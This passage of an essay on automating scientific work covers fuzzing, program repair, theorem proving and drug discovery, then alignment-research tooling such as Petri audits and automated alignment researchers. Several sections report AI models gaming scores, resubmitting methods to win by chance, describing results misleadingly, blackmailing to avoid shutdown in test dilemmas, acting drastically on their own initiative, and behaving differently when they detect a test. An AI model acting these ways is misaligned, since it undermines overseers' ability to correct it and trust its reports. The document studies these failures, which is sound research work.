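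The evidence is stronger for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug discovered using physics simulations and machine learning. In a trial of 259 patients that April Armstrong and colleagues published in 2024, about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses improved by at least 75% on a standard scale, compared with 6% on a placebo. Its owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the drug had also succeeded in larger trials. But another company's drug had already shown that blocking the same protein helps people with psoriasis, so simulations and machine learning were needed only to find a better molecule for a known target.

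These results show that computer-designed drugs can work, but not that they succeed more often than other drugs after passing safety trials. The only relevant count here ends in 2023.

### From running assays to reading them

Since Adam, robots have run experiments reliably, and software has chosen the next experiment within limits that people set. Machines now design recipes, mixtures and some drugs that work. Language models have widened the range of hypotheses a machine can propose, from genes in a yeast model to mechanisms of human disease.

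People still build most of the checks. They chose the X-ray test for A-Lab and the leukaemia cells for Co-Scientist. Robin proposed its own assay, but people changed it before using it.

Software can interpret experimental results, but its reliability varies. It worked in the protein experiment, which required little interpretation beyond the measurement itself. It was much less reliable for Adam's glutaminase gene and A-Lab's powders, where the right answer depended on an explanation the software had not evaluated. In both cases, people found the mistake by comparing the result with what other scientists already knew.

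## What has been automated in alignment research so far

AI laboratories have automated much of the work of testing how models behave. The best-known public tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

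### How a Petri audit works

An audit runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a description in ordinary language of a situation to try. For example, an AI agent at a fictional company comes across evidence of wrongdoing while summarising documents.
2. An *auditor* model plans the scenario and plays every part except that of the model under test. It writes that model's instructions, sends messages as the user, and makes up tools and the results they return.
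3. The model under test, or *target*, responds. The auditor adapts to what the target does, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach.
4. A *judge* model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other faults.
5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

With Petri, researchers can test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. Without such a tool, they have to write the fake emails and documents, run the model and read through the results themselves. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors, which each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judges, which graded every transcript, for a total of 1,086 sets of scores per target. Each score still comes from one model grading another, so this check is much less objective than a crash detector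 or a proof checker.

People decide which behaviours to look for. Users can write their own seeds or start from the more than 170 that come with the tool, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic's researchers spend most of their seed-writing time brainstorming behaviours, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They try rough drafts on a few models, read the transcripts, and rewrite a seed if the auditor did something they had not intended.

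People also investigate surprising results. In the first Petri tests, some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, even when the supposed offence was dumping clean water into the ocean. Researchers then varied the scenario one factor at a time and found that models were more likely to report when their instructions gave them more freedom to act.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. To make the audits more realistic, Anthropic's researchers rewrote seeds by hand and added a model that flags implausible moves by the auditor. Together these changes roughly halved how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the temptations had become too inconspicuous for some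 targets to notice, rather than because the targets' behaviour had improved.

Results also depend on how people set up the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving the auditor a codebase sometimes made it bring out less of the behaviour it was looking for, and found no convincing benefit from showing it transcripts of the target's past behaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers added reworded copies of their seeds so that the results would depend less on exact phrasing.

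### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Automated alignment researchers (AARs) look for ways to improve a model as well as test it. In the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, the AARs worked on a small-scale version of the future problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels examples for a stronger model to learn from. Many of the labels are wrong, and the aim is to train the strong model to do as well as if they had all been right.

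The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

```
PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model)
      / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)
```

Each term is a score on test questions kept out of training. Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75.

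Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, equivalent to 64.6% in this example. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, equivalent to 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

The agents thought up methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. A separate server scored their predictions. One method, which reached 0.78, estimated how likely each of the weak model's labels was to be right, based on the weak model's confidence and the answers the strong model already tended to give. It trained the strong model on the corrected labels, then used the improved model to correct them again.

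The 0.97 score overstates how well the agents' methods work elsewhere, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and choose the one that scored best. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods performed on new kinds of data. The first scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

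Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was because they had tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's own assessment of each answer. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents had worked on.

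Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. The researchers disqualified these entries. They had worked hard to make the data resistant to such tricks, but had not predicted any of the ones the agents found.

### Ten measured failures

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from one research problem to ten common faults in AI models, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Another version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each fault they chose three to five public benchmarks and a small open model that did badly on them. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for training methods to raise the scores. Each attempt got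 about half an hour of training on one processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

A method's score on each benchmark was its improvement over the original model divided by the largest possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so an agent could not do well by improving two benchmarks and neglecting a third. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

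| Failure | Gap closed by the best method |
| --- | --- |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power-seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
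| Sycophancy | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise these scores, so for each fault Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top method beat the original model on all ten. The improvement also appeared in nearly all the Petri audits and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

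For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

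An AI monitor checked all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39 (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, as measured by Petri. Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released version of Opus 4.8. This result is much more encouraging than the earlier one on Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve that same Petri score, which covers only the ten faults.

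### How much direction the agents needed

In the April study, giving each agent a different starting direction helped a lot, even when the direction was vague. One agent might get a suggestion to look inside the model, and another might get a suggestion to give some training examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and made slower progress, though they still ended with almost triple the human score.

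Agents performed worse with more detailed instructions. A fixed sequence of steps led them to run full experiments before doing a small test of the assumption behind an idea. They also did much worse when given a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because many of the ideas sounded good but didn't work.

In the August study, 30 runs that each started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

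These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the hints in April mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing, and variety seems to have mattered less in August. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, and across all ten faults, teams that explored more widely did not do better.

In the August study, every run began with a survey of published methods, with or without a researcher's suggestion. All the agents therefore had human ideas to draw on, and the comparison could not show whether such ideas help. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. The agents thus needed little personal guidance on problems that people had already written a lot about. In both studies, people also chose the problem and how to score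 it.

### A better score without better behaviour

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of method. Earlier research showed that AI models sometimes behave very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behavior out of Claude.

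Training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

On that test alone, the problem looked almost solved. But separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situations, showed no such improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider this sort of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

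The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations differ a lot from the test, in which the AI itself has to act, but they improved the test score just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better in the audits. Another approach, training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

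An agent trying only to improve scores on the dilemma test would have found little difference between training on dilemmas and training on advice, apart from the amount of data. The researchers could distinguish the two because they also ran a broader audit and gave its result more weight.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on another kind of judgment, choosing among research ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them. Models then read pairs of proposals and said which one was better.

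The researchers often disagreed. Before any discussion, one group's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for strong preferences. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers felt strongly and the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that a researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so its result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both very good at other work, did about as well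 as chance.

Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about four right of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models seem to have given too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to the question.

The benchmark treats researchers' judgments as the right answers, but nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right. The benchmark also leaves out close calls, where expert opinion gives the least guidance.

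*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead judges models' ideas against what researchers went on to publish. Six models read the literature of four research fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026. The models picked up the tasks and methods that people were working on but rarely arrived at the specific approaches that people took. Experts who compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models were not finding good ideas that everybody else had missed.

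Wen and colleagues question how much any of this matters. They argue that if experiments are cheap and the score is reliable, agents can try many ideas and may not need to know in advance which ones are good. This fairly describes their own study, but it is less convincing where each experiment is expensive, and running more experiments does not help anyone decide which score to trust.

### Inventing a training method

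Even with a score to guide them, agents can struggle to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

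Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, adjusted for how slowly Sol's method trained, and this small gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both described their results misleadingly, so people had to check everything.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included SDPO. They still could not fully match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

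Like the AAR studies, this test had a clear numerical score, so something else must explain why the agents did so much worse. The most likely reason is that they had to match a successful new invention. In April the agents only had to beat a week's tuning of older methods, and in August they had to beat ideas that nobody had been allowed to revise. Epoch AI used only one invention, though, and another might have been easier to match. The AI company Prime Intellect similarly found that none of the agents in its own autonomous research experiments produced a fundamentally new method. Stronger models differed from weaker ones partly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results.

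### Two rejected papers

Much research has no single score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

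One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

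Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, scoring two and one out of six. The agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own, but the agents gave up on them after small, inconclusive experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

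The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers raised many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. But the agents mostly added caveats when they should have rethought the experiment, and they gave fatal objections about as much weight as minor ones. It is hard to say how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

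Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it went wrong in much the same ways.

Newer models have appeared since and may well do better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including these two, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

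### Alignment research on the five stages

| Stage | What machines do | What people still mostly do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the check | Hold and grade audit conversations, score benchmarks | Read the most worrying transcripts |
| Generating candidates | Propose and try hundreds of training methods | Sometimes suggest starting points |
| Designing things that must pass | Find methods that reduce measured faults, mainly in small models | Refine methods for released models |
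| Building the check or harness | Simulate the users, tools and documents for an audit | Write seeds, choose benchmarks and scoring rules |
| Choosing aims and interpreting results | Choose the next experiment on a given problem | Choose the problem and decide what the scores mean |

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from thinking up and testing ideas to designing evaluations. In the August study, Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. They suggest, as future work, building a system that could turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test.

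The August agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore had each agent write a short paper explaining its method before seeing any results, and had another model compare the paper with the code.

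## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table uses the five stages from the start of the comparison. The delays are approximate because machines usually did a task badly for years before they did it well.

| Case | Check | What passing guarantees | Furthest machines have got | Delay | What people mostly do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | Crash or hang | A crash means a fault, in the program or the harness | Building harnesses, some fixes | 35 years from the first fuzz tests (1988) to machine-written harnesses (2023) | Decide which bugs matter, approve fixes |
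| Program repair | Test suite | Right output on those tests | Designing fixes, many of them wrong | 13 years from GenProg's trial (2012) to systems that fixed most of a set of planted flaws (2025) | Supply the right answers, review patches |
| Theorem proving to 2023 | Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Designing proofs for a few kinds of problem | 40 years from the Logic Theorist (1956) to the Robbins proof (1996) | Chose problems, supplied most ideas, wrote formal statements |
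| Theorem proving since 2024 | Proof checker | The same | Proving famous open problems, translating proofs | 30 years from the Robbins proof to those of 2026 | Choose most problems, vet statements, learn from the proofs |
| Drug screening | Assay | The compound has an effect in a dish | Testing in bulk, some molecule design | Roughly 30 years from screening robots to computer-designed drugs in trials | Choose targets, invent assays, run trials |
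| Robot laboratories | A measurement, such as an X-ray pattern | The result fits the hypothesis, though others may fit too | Designing recipes, choosing the next experiment | Almost none, since Adam chose its own experiments from the start | Pick questions and measurements, catch misreadings |

The stages did not arrive in a fixed order. For example, machines could write harnesses for fuzzers before they could write dependable fixes. Machines do not routinely choose the aims in any of the six cases.

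### Whether passing the check means success

One possible explanation is that machines take over design sooner where passing the check is nearly the same as succeeding. A proof that passes is correct, but a patch that passes may still be wrong, and a compound that passes usually fails in people. This fits the order of the fields by late 2026, when machines were settling famous open problems in mathematics and writing useful but unreliable patches, while very few computer-designed drugs had clearly worked in patients.

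These fields differ in many other ways, so comparisons within a field are better evidence. Coding agents passed far more of the PatchBench tasks when a patch only had to stop the original crash than when the program also had to behave correctly. Robot laboratories did well at making a protein more cheaply, where the measurement was almost the goal itself, and badly at recognising new materials, where the measurement was further from the goal.

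This explanation doesn't fit the timing, because proof checkers were already very strict in 1996, yet for nearly thirty years afterwards machines proved little that mathematicians cared about. A near-perfect check isn't necessary either, since the best agent in Team Atlanta's study correctly fixed most of the flaws even though the tests accepted many wrong patches.

The quality of the check seems to matter more for what happens after the design. If a proof checker had verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could accept that the hypothesis was true before anyone had read the proof. A software maintainer who accepted patches unread because they passed the tests would soon let in faulty ones.

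### Better generators

Most of the checks had been available for decades, so the delay may have depended on the generator. Language models began writing fuzzing harnesses in 2023. AI systems reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, patched most of the flaws DARPA had planted in 2025, and settled famous open problems in 2026. Crash detectors and proof checkers changed much less over those years.

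A better generator also means that a smaller share of the answers that pass an imperfect check are wrong. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 1% of the wrong ones. If only one in 1,000 random edits is correct, about ten wrong patches pass for each correct one, so about 9% of the passing patches are right. If half of a language model's patches are correct, 99% of those that pass the same tests are right. Real agents fall short of this because their wrong patches are plausible and pass more often. Even so, about 38% of Claude Code's passing patches in the AI Cyber Challenge comparison were wrong, compared with about 95% of GenProg's.

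Generators improved partly through training against checks, which is the basis of Wei's verifier's law. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the training environment has to be resettable and efficient, so that the model can start again and make many attempts. A prover can abandon a failed proof and start another at once, whereas a clinical trial may take years and researchers cannot return a patient to their starting condition for another attempt.

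These cases make it hard to separate the effect of a faithful check from the effect of a fast one. Checks in mathematics are both faithful and fast, and drug discovery relies on slow trials partly because the faster tests are not faithful.

The cost of finding a drug rose even as chemists made far more compounds, which shows that making more candidates does not ensure better ones. Better-designed molecules may not be enough either, because AI-discovered drugs did no better than others in the few early trials that tested for a benefit.

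### Amdahl's law and the work that is left

When machines speed up one part of a job, the rest takes up a larger share of the time. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the classic argument against expecting too much from computers with many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. Designers might halve that share but would probably not cut it to a third. The whole job could therefore run only five to seven times as fast, however many processors shared the other work.

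The paper has no formula, but later writers turned the argument into one. If a fraction *p* of the time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, then:

```
speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)
```

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and machines can speed up 80 days' worth of the work.

| | Machines' part | People's part | Total | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80 days | 20 days | 100 days | 1 |
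| Machines' part 100 times faster | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Machines' part 1,000 times faster | 0.08 | 20 | 20.08 | 4.98 |
| 100 times faster, people's part halved | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 9.3 |

Faster machines alone can never make the project more than five times faster, because people's work would still take 20 of the original 100 days. After the first improvement, that work makes up 96% of the project's time. Making the machines another ten times faster would then save less than a day, while halving the time people's work takes would save ten days.

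The maximum overall speedup is lower if machines speed up a smaller share of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a project that spends 20% of its time generating candidates. Making that part 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235.

The work in several of the cases moved roughly as Amdahl's law would suggest. Fuzzers ran cheaply around the clock, and the shortage was of harnesses. Once language models wrote harnesses and read code, the shortage was of people to assess and fix what they found. The same thing happened inside an AI company, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human code review had become a new bottleneck. (Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate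 the gain in productivity.)

There is also some evidence from the American economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that about 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had kept improving their machines but had never automated another task after 1950. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT's research tool to work out which tasks firms had automated and when. But it fits the experience of drug companies, which got little from ever-faster screening while the other stages stayed much the same.

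Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work left to people stays the same. At curl it grew, because easier searching produced more findings for people to sort. The extra work had some benefit, since many of the findings were real bugs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites John Gustafson's standard reply to Amdahl, that people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner.

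Excellent choices of experiment can also partly make up for slow experiments, as a commenter points out in the forum exchange *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*. In drug discovery, for example, a more predictive assay would let researchers send fewer useless compounds into trials.

The claim that work moves to whatever machines can't do is close to a tautology as an explanation. It is useful only if the remaining work delays the rest, and whether it does varies by case. A software vulnerability stays open until somebody accepts a fix, but machines can keep finding proofs even if mathematicians fall behind in understanding them.

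The work left to humans eventually gets automated too. Writing harnesses was the bottleneck in fuzzing until models learned to do it. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Still, it is reasonable to expect the next bottleneck to be harder. Amdahl noted that designers had overcome one obstacle after another, but also that "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks".

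### Did early automation cause later automation?

The dates suggest that each stage, from running checks to generating candidates to design, did not lead to the next. Fuzzing was 35 years old when language models began to write harnesses, and automated theorem proving was nearly 70 when AI systems began to settle famous problems. Fields relying on their own efforts would probably not have made such large advances within about three years of each other. A general-purpose technology from outside these fields explains the timing much better.

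Many of the older methods also had little influence on later work. Nobody turned AM's rules of thumb into a system that could choose good research problems, and EQP's rule of favoring short equations contributed little to the Riemann proof.

Earlier automation nevertheless supplied a good deal of what the new generators needed:

- **Checks.** A model could find out whether a proof or a patch passed without waiting for an expert.
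- **Infrastructure.** OSS-Fuzz could already build and run more than 1,000 projects. Google (2024) added an index that gave the model each project's function definitions and existing tests, so it had less reason to invent missing details.
- **Benchmarks.** Developers could see whether a new system was better than the last. Researchers reused GenProg's 105 bugs and DARPA's 63 planted flaws in this way.
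- **Training signal.** AlphaProof learned from Lean's verdicts. More generally, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, credit reinforcement learning on answer keys, unit tests and formal checkers with large gains in mathematical reasoning and programming.

Using a field's automated checks to train models blurs the line between what comes from inside the field and what comes from outside it. Test suites and proof checkers helped make general-purpose models good at code and mathematics, and those models were then used in both fields.

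The earlier automation did not supply knowledge of what a good patch or proof looks like, which came mostly from code and papers that people had written. It also didn't supply the ability to read a function's documentation and guess what the programmer meant, which neither EvoSuite nor GenProg had.

Robin and Google's Co-Scientist suggest that machines can start designing without much prior automation. Both systems proposed drug candidates by reading papers, without robots or formal checks, though people then had to test the proposals. So the early automation of testing probably did not cause the later automation of design, but it made the new systems' proposals much easier to test and in some fields helped to train those systems.

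### Whether judgment becomes more valuable

If machines do everything except the judging, people who judge well might be in great demand. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb are the best-known proponents of this view. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Digitopoly, 2016), an early version of the argument, says that as machines make prediction cheaper, demand for human judgment will rise because people use the two together, just as cheaper printers increase demand for ink.

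They use "prediction" to mean using known information to fill in what is missing, and "judgment" to mean working out how good or bad each result of an action would be. One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose a model predicts that a £100 payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, so approving it costs the bank £2 on average. If refusing an honest customer costs £5 in lost goodwill, refusal costs £4.90 on average and the bank should approve. If refusing an honest customer costs only £1, refusal costs £0.98 on average and the bank should refuse. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the bank can't use it to decide until somebody has estimated the cost of refusing an honest customer.

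*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) turns this into a model in which judging takes time. With a good prediction, people know which situation they are in and need to judge only that one. The paper concludes that prediction and judgment are generally complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Better prediction is wasted if judging is so slow that nobody does it. The two become substitutes if judging is quick enough for people to consider every situation in advance, because prediction then mostly saves them work.

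In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) separate two kinds of judgment. They find that better tools always raise the value of being able to spot opportunities for improvement, but not always the value of knowing which action pays off. In their simplest case, a worker has a probability *g* of spotting another improvement each time, and each one is worth *M* after costs, so the expected total is *gM*/(1 − *g*). If *M* is 1, a worker who spots the next improvement half the time can expect a total of 1, and one who spots it 90% of the time can expect 9. A tool that doubles *M* adds 1 to the first worker's expected total and 9 to the second's.

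The cases partly support this. Demand for the attention of curl's maintainers has risen, but that hasn't made them rich, and they mostly report overload. In mathematics, most of the young researchers in the MIT survey had become less hopeful about an academic career. Judgment can become more valuable without providing work for more people, particularly if a few experts can each direct many machines.

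The economists also define judgment more narrowly than choosing aims, choosing checks and interpreting results. Whether A-Lab's powders were new materials is a question of fact, so answering it counts as prediction in their terms, and their theory gives no reason to think that people will keep that job. Deciding how remote a risk must be before curl stops calling a bug a vulnerability is much closer to what they mean by judgment.

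### Whether machines can learn judgment

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote that only humans provide judgment. A year later they conceded that as people exercise more judgment, there are more opportunities to study it and program it into machines. If so, the rise in the value of human judgment could be temporary.

Tong and colleagues tried to teach a model scientific taste. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. A model read the titles and abstracts, guessed which had more citations and received a reward when it was right. The training raised one model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, and the improvement carried over to papers published after the training period. They then used a trained model to reward a second model for proposing research ideas.

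The result shows that a model can learn to predict which papers researchers will cite. Whether that amounts to taste depends on how well citations track the value of research, and fashionable topics also attract citations. Training a second model to produce ideas that the first scores highly is a search against a proxy, and drug companies' experience suggests checking the proxy's predictive validity before searching harder.

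Anthropic tested a more practical sort of judgment. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier scored 51%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time. Nobody knows how common the two kinds of moment are, so the figures can't show whether models or researchers are better overall, but the models are improving.

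These decisions concern the next step towards a goal somebody has already chosen. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals, and suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. That is plausible where there is a record of good and bad choices to learn from. It is less clear what a model would learn from when people disagree about what they want. Even if a model could predict exactly what curl's maintainers would decide, they would still be entitled to decide differently.

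### How much six cases can support

The table has only six cases, and they are not independent, because the recent advances in most of them come largely from language models. This makes it hard to tell the three explanations apart, especially since the fields with the most faithful checks also tend to have the fastest checks.

Hindsight also affects the dates. Whether automatic program repair arrived in 2012 or 2025 depends on how many wrong patches one tolerates, and it is tempting to pick the date that fits one's argument.

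Several of the cases are also still changing. A similar table made at the end of 2023 would have shown that provers had needed 40 years to settle one fairly obscure problem in algebra. The next advance came within three years, so a reader who expected it to take another 40 would have been badly wrong.

Drug discovery may eventually help show whether the quality of the check or of the generator matters most. If it is the check, drugs designed by better AI models should keep failing at about the usual rate in the first trials of whether they help patients, until researchers develop better assays and disease models. If it is the generator, the success rate should rise even without better assays and disease models.

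## Whether the precedents carry over to alignment research

Alignment researchers have some quick checks, such as benchmarks and audits graded by a second model, but none directly shows whether a highly capable AI system will behave well once people depend on it. How well the precedents from other fields carry over depends mostly on how much this limitation matters.

### Faults that researchers can measure

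In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says he grew more optimistic during 2025. Early that year, new models from several companies were lying, cheating on coding tests and, in experiments, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Anthropic added some training data for such scenarios, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the behaviour almost disappeared from its tests.

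That alone would be weak evidence, because Kutasov and colleagues later showed that training on such scenarios can improve the test score and little else. But models' results on Anthropic's broader automated audits also improved over about six months. Leike judged that the models' awareness of being tested explained only a small part of this improvement.

Other areas of alignment research have usable scores too. Weak-to-strong supervision uses performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the performance gap that a method closes. Control research, which tries to prevent a model from doing damage even if the model is misaligned, can use automated attacks to test its methods. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise for it, and revising it until it is hard to game.

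Alignment managers already seem to value partial automation. In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

Wen and colleagues expect researchers to spend the time they save on vaguer and riskier questions, the ones that most need human judgment. They also found it much quicker to understand and verify their agents' methods than to invent such methods themselves. This fits co-author Leike's premise that evaluation is often easier than generation. If so, the bottleneck moves to designing evaluations that agents can optimise for without exploiting flaws in them.

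Writing harnesses became the bottleneck in fuzzing until language models could write them. The same could happen with alignment evaluations, but they are harder to check. A fuzzing harness is at least partly working if it compiles and reaches new code, whereas a test for deception can run without errors and still measure something other than deception.

### Research taste

Forecasts of AI's near-term limits have a poor recent record. In March, Africa (2026) tentatively predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that automating well-defined mathematics would lag 6 to 12 months behind automating machine-learning experiments. By the autumn, AI systems were settling famous open problems in mathematics.

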